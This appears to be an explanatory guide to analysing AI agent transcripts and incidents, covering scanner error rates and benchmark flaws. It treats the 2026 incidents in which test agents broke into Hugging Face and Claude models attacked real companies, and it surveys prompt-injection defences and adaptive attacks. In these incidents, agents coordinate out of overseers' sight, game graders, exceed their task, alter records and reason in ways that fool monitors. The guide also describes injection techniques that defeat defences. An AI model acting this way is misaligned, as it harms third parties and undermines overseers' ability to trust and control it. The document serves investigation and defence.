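Recall is 18/20, or 90%. Precision is 18/118, or about 15%, so most flags are false alarms even though the scanner wrongly flags only 1% of harmless runs. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events because this scanner labels 99% of transcripts correctly, while one that never flagged anything would score 99.8%. Researchers often report the F1 score instead, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is 0.26 here.

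The scanner's flags would also put the leak rate at 1.18%, about six times the true 0.2%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about rare breaches of content rules: when 0.1% of items break a rule, a false positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. It recommends a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen formula. If *m* is the measured rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

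true rate = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.0118 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), which is 0.2%. However, small changes in the estimate of *f* change the result a lot. An estimate of 0.9% instead of 1% would give 0.31%, and an estimate of 1.2% would give a rate below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval along with the corrected rate.

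To estimate these error rates, people must label both flagged and unflagged transcripts. Reading the 118 flagged runs would give the precision exactly. Recall is much harder to estimate, because a random sample of 500 unflagged runs would probably contain neither of the two missed leaks. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate that a useful estimate of recall takes about 100 confirmed cases. Finding that many would require screening about 1,000 transcripts if one run in ten contains a case, or 50,000 at the leak rate in the example. The company could instead stage leaks in a test mailbox and mix the resulting transcripts with the real ones, although staged leaks may be easier to spot.

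Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw and compared their results with human labels. F1 scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.74, far below the refusal scanner's 0.998. One scanner for broken tools detected 74% of cases and left 89% of clean runs unflagged, but its F1 of 0.27 implies that only about one in six flags was correct. This was probably because failed commands were common and the scanner had no information about which failures the designers had intended. In one benchmark, for example, installing missing packages was part of the task.

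The scanners still found real problems, including some that people would have struggled to find unaided. In one case, an agent was supposed to run three scripts and read labels off the resulting chart, but it took the labels from the plotting code without running the scripts. The human labels are also an imperfect standard, because the graders could see the scanner's output while labelling the test set, which may have biased them towards it. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the output from graders.

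Missed cases also weaken the evidence from a clean result. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 clean runs if every failure is caught. Mohl and colleagues estimate that it takes about 75 with people who catch 80% of failures, and about 120 with a scanner that catches half.

### The airline case

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark score alone can mislead in three ways. It may misrepresent what the agent can do, for example when the agent looks up the answers online or fails because a tool is broken. It may also be a poor measure of how useful the agent is in practice. In one study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code fixes that passed a popular benchmark. Finally, the score may hide dangerous behavior, since an agent that fails through a typing error and one that fails by deleting a code branch both score zero.

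They propose four principles and apply them to the airline part of TAU-bench, in which an agent handles bookings for a simulated customer and must follow a written policy.

1. Decide which of the three problems to investigate. Here, the researchers first asked whether the test underestimated the agents.
2. Confirm that the logs contain what the question requires. A judge cannot tell whether an agent broke the rules without seeing the rules, so the judges received the full prompt and the reference answer as well as the log.
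3. Write a rubric (a step-by-step procedure for labelling) and check its labels against people's, preferably on transcripts that nobody used to write it.
4. Measure how the labels relate to outcomes, and make no causal claim without an experiment or something close to one.

The researchers looked for tasks on which nearly every agent failed, or on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then judged whether the failed runs should have counted as failures, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors.

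The benchmark's main score is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average for 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original figure was nearly 50% too low. The agents must have averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. A wrong answer key would produce scores that low, but so would very hard tasks, so the claim that the tasks were faulty depends on the manual check. Correcting the tasks and rerunning the agents would have been a more direct test.

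The manual check was necessary because only 23 of the 35 tasks GPT-5 flagged were among the 25. An earlier team at Amazon had also reviewed the benchmark by hand, and its verdicts differed from the manual check on 9 of the 50 tasks.

A second analysis, closer to security, covered the 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The rubric counted a violation as the result of persuasion if it came after the customer's pressure and granted the request. Some agents might have broken the policy without any pressure, and only a rerun with a less insistent customer could show how many.

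### Whether it happened and how often

Finding out whether a coding agent has ever deleted a database requires a different scanner from finding out how often this happens. One confirmed transcript is enough to show that a rare act has occurred. Kirgis and colleagues advise keeping missed cases to a minimum, since a person can easily check the few runs that the scanner flags. CAISI likewise started with "overzealous" AI reviewers when it searched for cheating in its tests, then reduced the false alarms by hand. The 15% precision in the invoice example would not be a serious problem here, because someone could read all 118 flagged transcripts in a few days.

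Measuring how often a behavior occurs requires a random or complete sample from a stated population, and estimates of both false positives and false negatives. Transluce measured how often coding agents weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission, and found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 of its own. It refined the judge's rubric on 100 random runs, then had a second model argue against every severe verdict. This guards against false positives but cannot recover cases the first judge missed. If 1% of clean sessions were wrongly flagged, those errors would account for about half of the 1.9%. Transluce also warns against comparing models on these data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

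An attack's success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Every model failed at least once. Participants made 271,588 attempts and saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Neither percentage is the risk to an ordinary user, since the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

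### Very long runs with sub-agents

Some runs are too long for a person to read even once. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents software for such runs and demonstrates it on an agent that had to write a machine learning paper. The run produced about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work delegated to sub-agents. It included 79 sub-agent launches and eight context compactions, in which the earlier history was shortened to make room.

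Transect places everything on one timeline, numbered by the model's outputs. Some of its scanners only extract recorded facts, such as token use, human messages and compactions. Others use language models to label what the agent was doing. Each label links to the turns it came from, so a reviewer can check it against the original.

An added scanner traced shared files and found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, 346 of them between sub-agents. For a prompt injection, such a record would show which sub-agents opened a file after a compromised sub-agent had written to it, but not whether they followed the instructions inside. The standard labels for sub-agents have a similar limit, because they describe what the main agent asked for, which may differ from what the sub-agent did.

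Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. All five labels agreed for 82% of the outputs, but Claude could have repeated the same mistake each time. Only two outputs received the label "hypothesising". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or Claude may have missed them because it could give each output only one main label.

When a task has several attempts, Transect analyses the earliest successful one by default. A security investigator looking for the cause of a failure therefore has to select the failed attempts.

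### From a pattern to a cause

A pattern across logs suggests a cause, but only an intervention, such as an ablation, tests it. If the scanner shows that most leaks came from the finance department, the cause could be a riskier configuration, but finance staff also receive more invoices and probably more malicious email. To separate these explanations, the engineers would send the same email to test mailboxes with each configuration.

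In Transect's timeline, a new phase of work began within three steps of 18 of the human operator's 57 messages. Pilditch and colleagues caution that these associations are not causal effects, since the operator may have been responding to a change already under way. The run also had 129 phases, or a new one every four or five outputs, so some would have begun near a message by chance.

In the prompt injection contest, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a phrase may be common in successful attacks because those people liked it. Dziemian and colleagues went beyond the logs by trying attacks on other models and scenarios, and found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. This tests whether an attack transfers, but not which part of its wording makes it work.

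Two studies of long tasks show how an intervention can help identify causes. In one, described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a language model judge read more than 3,100 agent runs and sorted the failures into seven categories, including the accumulation of earlier errors. In the other, coding agents fixed a series of bugs in one project. They fixed 58.9% when the researchers restored the project to a correct state before each bug, and 36.5% when they had to continue from the state that earlier fixes had left. This difference shows that the inherited state caused some of the failures, whereas the first study only shows how often a judge blamed earlier errors. Such tests are still rare. When two AI coders classified 41 papers on agent failures for Pakhomov and Nijkamp, one coder found only one paper that restored a run partway through and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

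## What did transcripts explain in the 2026 cases of AI agents attacking real systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Outside investigators could read the reasoning of nearly all the agents involved but could not rerun the main model to test their explanations. In the same month, a review found that Claude models had also broken into real companies' systems during tests. The developer could rerun those models, and the results did not support some of its first explanations.

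### The attack on Hugging Face and the investigation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. But on 8 July, agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

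On 10 July one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found on the public internet, and the next day agents entered the company's production systems. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

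Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their key actions, in order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
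5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the seventh question. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but relied mainly on a copy of the message board and the agents' transcripts. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which together made up over 70,000 messages and files.

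### How the set of transcripts grew

The original plan was for a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and each time their account changed considerably.

| Visit | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | The investigators drafted a report but could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | They worked out approximate times, sorted the messages by type and found that most of the attack was missing |
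| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | They could see who had written and read most messages, and learned that agents had altered some records |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much this search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the authors of only three of those in their transcripts. That is 20%, but the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 45%. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages and got a similar result, tracing only 25% of them.

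For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI found them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent, and 93 to the exact action that posted the message. METR concludes that the agents in this set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts contain only slightly over 90% of it, because many have gaps or end too early.

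The fuller set of transcripts showed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared in many messages, was the name of an agent. The investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. The name usually referred to an agent that sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Someone with only the first 285 transcripts could have described the break-in fairly well but would have missed much of the organisation behind it.

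The transcripts also had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. They looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance in a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times, one at a time, and predicted each from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the typical error elsewhere is probably larger. The estimates are accurate enough to show that one day's work led to the next day's attack, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first.

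### What the reasoning added to the timeline

A timeline of the attack would not explain why agents attacked another company when they didn't need to do so to submit correct answers. Three days earlier, within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.

Part of the explanation is that many tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into with the specified weakness. Agents often concluded this in their reasoning and began looking for ways to cheat. They did not just submit the flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a model to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this check, but according to METR, OpenAI did not use one, so the agents could have received full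 marks by submitting the flags.

The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how this grader worked. The investigators had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts found that 97 were interested in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. They judged the scoring system to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other runs for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want to see an earlier run for the solution, clues about the grading, or both.

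The agents' behaviour supports their stated reasoning, which can mislead on its own. They already had the flags, and most of the board's activity before the attack was about making a false solution look genuine. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results might help others learn about the scoring. The agent that sent so many assignments also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once others found no connection to the test systems. This last evidence is weaker, because the transcript ended shortly afterwards and the agent may just have run out of budget.

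Many agents also noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, which rules out the explanation that they did not know they were exceeding their task. One justified carrying on by writing "task impossible, peers doing it." One agent refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. One of them reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

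The mistaken belief remains a well-supported hypothesis rather than a proven cause, because none of this evidence comes from a causal test. The investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attackers, since OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. With access to it, they could have replayed some runs from the point where an agent first obtained its flag, adding a note that nobody would read the transcript. If the agents had then submitted their flags and stopped, that would have proven the mistaken belief was a cause.

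The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why they so readily accepted requests from strangers on the board, but the investigators could not pursue this explanation.

### AI analysts and their mistakes

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of sub-agents. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free, and included 12 separate searches over the full set of transcripts. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could check only a small part of their work.

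The investigators still caught several errors. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for altered records missed several cases that the investigators already knew about. The search for agents that thought of alerting humans returned ten results, some of them false alarms.

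The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

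This kind of error is harder to correct than an ordinary scanner's false alarms, because an analyst biased toward the agents it studies will mostly err in one direction, and a second analyst running on the same model may repeat the mistake. METR warns that its examples may make the agents' reasoning look more innocent, and their teamwork more impressive, than they really were. Its finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is therefore less certain than its count of how many agents used the board.

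GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. They believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, although nobody could have read that much material in six days.

The transcripts were also not fully reliable, because the agents had altered parts of about 7% of them. The alterations METR found were all small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

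### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day as METR and could examine things METR could not, including the training of the research model. Its reviewers read through the reasoning in past training runs and found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface offered no way to do this. The agent gave itself more control over the system than it was supposed to have, changed the time and received a reward. Such rewards would make similar behaviour more likely later. Over one training run, agents also became more likely to share data with each other through channels they were not meant to use.

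OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of three contributing factors: impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents. For the first, it reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

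This association is very strong, but it does not isolate the effect of impossibility. Agents with hard tasks also worked longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work. Giving agents the same amount of time on solvable and unsolvable tasks could separate the effect of impossibility from that of working time.

OpenAI ran one experiment on a possible cause, using a new test it built to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. When OpenAI replaced the simple set-up used for research models with the system prompt and scaffold of its commercial coding agent, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level. These results are preliminary, and they do not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the scaffold because OpenAI changed both together.

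The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions, while METR thinks most were trying to understand the scoring. This matters for prevention because keeping the solutions off the internet would remove only the motive OpenAI describes. Agents trying to learn how the scorer worked would still have a reason to look for the scorer.

The main weakness of OpenAI's report as an explanation is that it summarises the agents' reasoning but quotes almost none of it, so readers cannot use it to settle this. METR printed short passages, within limits that OpenAI set, so readers can at least judge whether the quoted words support METR's interpretation. METR's case also seems stronger because it accounts for the agents' decision to continue after they had the flags. But many agents had both motives, so an account that names only one is incomplete.

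The reports also differ on the altered records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found altered records in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. The two statements may refer to different logs, but anyone using those transcripts as evidence would need to know whether they do.

OpenAI had evidence of a problem before the attack. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Although staff knew what the agents were doing, OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not yet see why the communication mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

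### How independent was the investigation?

In July 2026, before its visits to OpenAI, METR proposed how such investigations should work. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wanted companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review the work, and would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

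The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of this. The investigators could not run the main model or study its training. They also agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI set the dates they would cover and could redact non-public information from their report. Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. Some want investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that US authorities have after a plane crash, and want a law to require it if necessary.

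METR had acknowledged part of the problem in a footnote to its report. Its work depends on good relations with companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It admits that these concerns influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions and considers the investigation a strong precedent. It accepted no payment apart from the free model time.

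This answer is frank, but readers still cannot tell which judgement calls were affected. The best evidence of the investigators' independence is that they tested OpenAI's first selection of transcripts, found that it left out most of the attack and said so in their draft. OpenAI then supplied a much better set. Even this check relied on a copy of the message board that OpenAI had made on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the server that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had changed the board significantly. The objection is harder to answer for the excluded questions, because careful work on the transcripts could not make up for leaving those questions out.

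### Claude and the prompt that was wrong

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outside company called Irregular had built the tests as hacking exercises against fictional targets.

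The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. They did not limit where it could search for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the internet was in fact available. The six runs made up three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company's systems were real and carried on.
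- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.
- An internal research model broke into systems that had nothing to do with the exercise. It stopped after it recognised that they belonged to a real company.

The prompt makes a more innocent explanation possible for transcripts that would otherwise seem to show models knowingly attacking strangers. A model that has been told it cannot reach the internet has some reason to treat everything it finds as part of the exercise, especially since such tests often include realistic details. Anthropic therefore judged in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also thought that a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have prevented them.

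There was already some evidence against this. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. The prompt cannot explain Opus 4.7's behaviour either, since that model had recognised that its target was real.

### What changed when Anthropic reran the models

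In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed, because it had based them only on what Claude wrote. By then, it had also questioned the models at different points in the transcripts and rerun them from edited transcripts.

In one test, separate copies of Mythos 5 were given each tool result without the rest of the transcript, and they classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly identified such signs in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but something earlier in the run had biased it towards treating the system as a simulation.

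Anthropic then changed what Mythos 5 saw shortly before it took a harmful step:

| Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the system was real | At one point, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful step about as often as before |
| Added a plain statement that the host was on the live internet | The model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
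| Added a reminder of the scope just before the step | 90% of reruns stopped |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | 40% of reruns stopped |
| Added no reminder | No reruns stopped |

The false prompt plausibly contributed to the attacks, but it no longer seems enough to explain them. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the systems were simulated, making it doubt this should have reduced the attacks. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the evidence with bias and pursued its task recklessly. The reminders also suggest that an instruction the model had just received could lose influence after a few turns of the model's own activity.

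These reruns do not show what would have happened with an accurate prompt from the beginning. Anthropic made its changes at a point where the transcript already contained many steps towards the attack, so the model may have been continuing what it had started. In longer reruns, another Claude model invented the tool results, and language models graded the outcomes. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between versions than in any single percentage. It also generally trusts the models' reasoning and answers to questions more than reruns, because researchers have more experience with those kinds of evidence. But a model's answers can depend on who it is told will read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one question, and in 27% when told that the operators would not read its answer.

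In July, Anthropic reported that its most recent model, a research model, had stopped by itself, and took this as grounds for cautious optimism. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised the real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the July optimism had rested on one transcript with an unusually good ending. Even if every further ten actions had carried the same independent chance, the model would have needed about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping.

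The research model's original target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, leaving the model with a task it could not complete. In a further test, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. This resembles the Hugging Face case, where most of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones that no model had ever solved. The evidence from Anthropic's test is better because Anthropic added the option to end the task and saw the behaviour change.

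Opus 4.7 responded to a different change. It had assumed the real company was a permitted target, and it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The three models received similar prompts and did similar harm, but the explanation for each is somewhat different. Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training but found no single root cause.

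Mythos 5's reasoning misled software as well as people. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the monitor relied on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. METR's analysts had made a similar mistake when they accepted an agent's view of its own actions. A monitor that also checks which systems an agent has contacted would be harder to mislead.

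Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to look through the transcripts and missed a group of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR. They included one more incident, which brought the total to four. It dated from January 2026, and the model was an early Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

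METR's investigation at Anthropic has broader terms than the one at OpenAI. It is due to last eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic also said in July that METR would be able to run the relevant models, which it could not do with the main model in the Hugging Face case. By 30 September 2026, METR had not listed a report from this investigation among its posts.

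## What should a report recommend, and how is a recommendation tied to a cause?

Once investigators know which conditions made a failure possible, they can recommend changing them. A usable recommendation has five parts: the cause it addresses, who can act on it, the change itself, a test that would show whether the change worked, and the risk that would remain. "Strengthen the assistant's defences against prompt injection" includes only the change, and describes it so vaguely that an engineer would not know where to begin or how to tell when the work was done.

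### Two remedies for the email assistant

To find out why the attack worked, the engineers varied the wording of the malicious email. They now keep the wording fixed and change the system. The results are again invented.

The engineers first try marking retrieved text as data. The scaffold puts a marker before and after each email, and the system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions between the markers. When they rerun the original email 50 times, the assistant forwards the invoice in 9 runs, compared with 34 before. The 95% intervals are about 10% to 31% and 54% to 79%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result also supports the causal claim that the lack of marking contributed to the attack's success.

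They then try requiring the employee's approval before the assistant sends anything to an outside address. The employee sees the recipient and the attachment before deciding. The model may follow the hidden text just as often, but the invoice stays in the company unless the employee approves sending it.

| | Mark retrieved text | Require approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The scaffold pasted in emails with nothing to separate them from instructions | The assistant could write to outside addresses without asking |
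| Who can act | The engineers who maintain the scaffold | The product team and whoever grants permissions |
| Change | Add markers and an instruction about them | Add a confirmation screen that shows the recipient and attachment |
| Test | Rerun the email 50 times, then try new emails written to defeat the markers | Make the assistant attempt to send, and check the mail server's log |
| Remaining risk | The original email still works in about one run in five, and others may work more often | Employees may approve without reading, and other tools may leak data |

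Naming who can act also rules out some advice. This company rents its model and cannot retrain it, so a recommendation to retrain belongs in a report to the provider.

Marking makes the model less likely to obey the hidden text, while approval limits the harm when the model does obey. A report should state which of these effects a fix has, because "fixed" could mean either. Showing that marking works requires measuring how often the model still obeys, and a new model version could make the same markers less effective. Engineers can check the approval step directly because it is ordinary code, but its success depends on people paying attention to what they approve.

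The company would do best to use both. If employees wrongly approved one request in ten, the leak rate would fall from 18% to 1.8%, assuming the two failures were independent. They may not be, because an email that misleads the model by resembling a real payment task could easily mislead the employee too.

### Turning the finding into a regression test

A regression test is one that engineers rerun after every change to check that an old failure has not come back. For the email assistant, it would consist of the malicious email, a copy of the test mailbox, the settings, the rule for judging success and the number of runs.

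Testing the approval step is simple, since a single message that leaves without approval is a failure. Testing the markers requires a threshold. Suppose the engineers run the email 50 times after each update and investigate if the invoice leaks 16 times or more. If the true rate is still 18%, they will get a false alarm about once in 80 such tests. They will almost certainly notice if the markers stop working altogether, but they will miss a rise to 30% more than half the time. They would need more runs to detect smaller changes like this reliably.

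The engineers should also occasionally run the test with the fix switched off. If the malicious email no longer works on an undefended assistant, the test can't show whether the fix works. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against prompt injection and found that the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence would have looked nearly perfect on that model.

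The test should also include ordinary work, such as sending a real invoice to a real customer. Two of the filters that Ma and colleagues tested, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced agents' completion rate on normal tasks by a quarter to a half because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

### Why a fix must face attackers who adapt

A regression test uses the same email every time, but an attacker whose email fails can write another. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the researchers broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Their methods included a program that repeatedly rewrote attacks and kept the best ones, and a contest with over 500 human participants.

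One of the 12, spotlighting, is very close to the marking fix because it uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. On a standard benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, gave similar results. One attack beat it by presenting the malicious action as a required step in the user's own task, so reminding the model of that task did not help. The fall from 34 leaks to 9 therefore shows only how the marking fix performed against one email, and a better-written email could undo most of it.

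Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can hold at all. This is standard in security research, but a company might reasonably wonder whether its own attackers would go to such lengths. Ma and colleagues show that they may not need to. In their method, a language model looks at the attacks tried so far and how often each succeeded, guesses what kind of defence is in place, and writes a new attack. It gets six rounds and never sees inside the target. These are some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model:

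| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

An attack's success depends on the model as well as the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time.

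Defences that limit what an agent may do generally held up better, but several of them made the agent less useful. DRIFT reduced the share of normal tasks completed by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and by 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL, which tracks where information came from, was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Two others, Progent and ROPE, reduced it by at most 7 points.

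The user's request also made a large difference. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole action, and 54.2% when the user left the action to the retrieved text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An attack can then look like another item on the list. A report on the email assistant should therefore give separate results for "summarise my mail" and "deal with my inbox".

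Other tests support the same conclusion. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that, on a small open model, some of the best defences on a fixed benchmark failed up to 50% of the time under adaptive attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attempts to extract secrets from a model under nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a check on the model's answers, written in ordinary code, let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts. This is good evidence for putting the final check outside the model, though recognising a known secret is probably easier than deciding whether an invoice should go to a particular address.

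A fix that passes an adaptive test this year may need retesting when better attacking models appear. Newer models had become much harder to attack by late 2026, and Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks from a large public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then built a stronger attacker, in which teams of AI agents work on the same attack, share notes and can see one another's best attempts. It succeeded even against models that had seemed robust, and every target's resistance fell when a more capable model did the attacking.

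This rate may differ from the failure rate of real products for two reasons. The Gemini models ran without the protections that normally surround them. The attackers' goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's vital signs during a request to book tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether models follow instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether they recognise danger. A model that follows these harmless instructions might still refuse to send a stranger an invoice.

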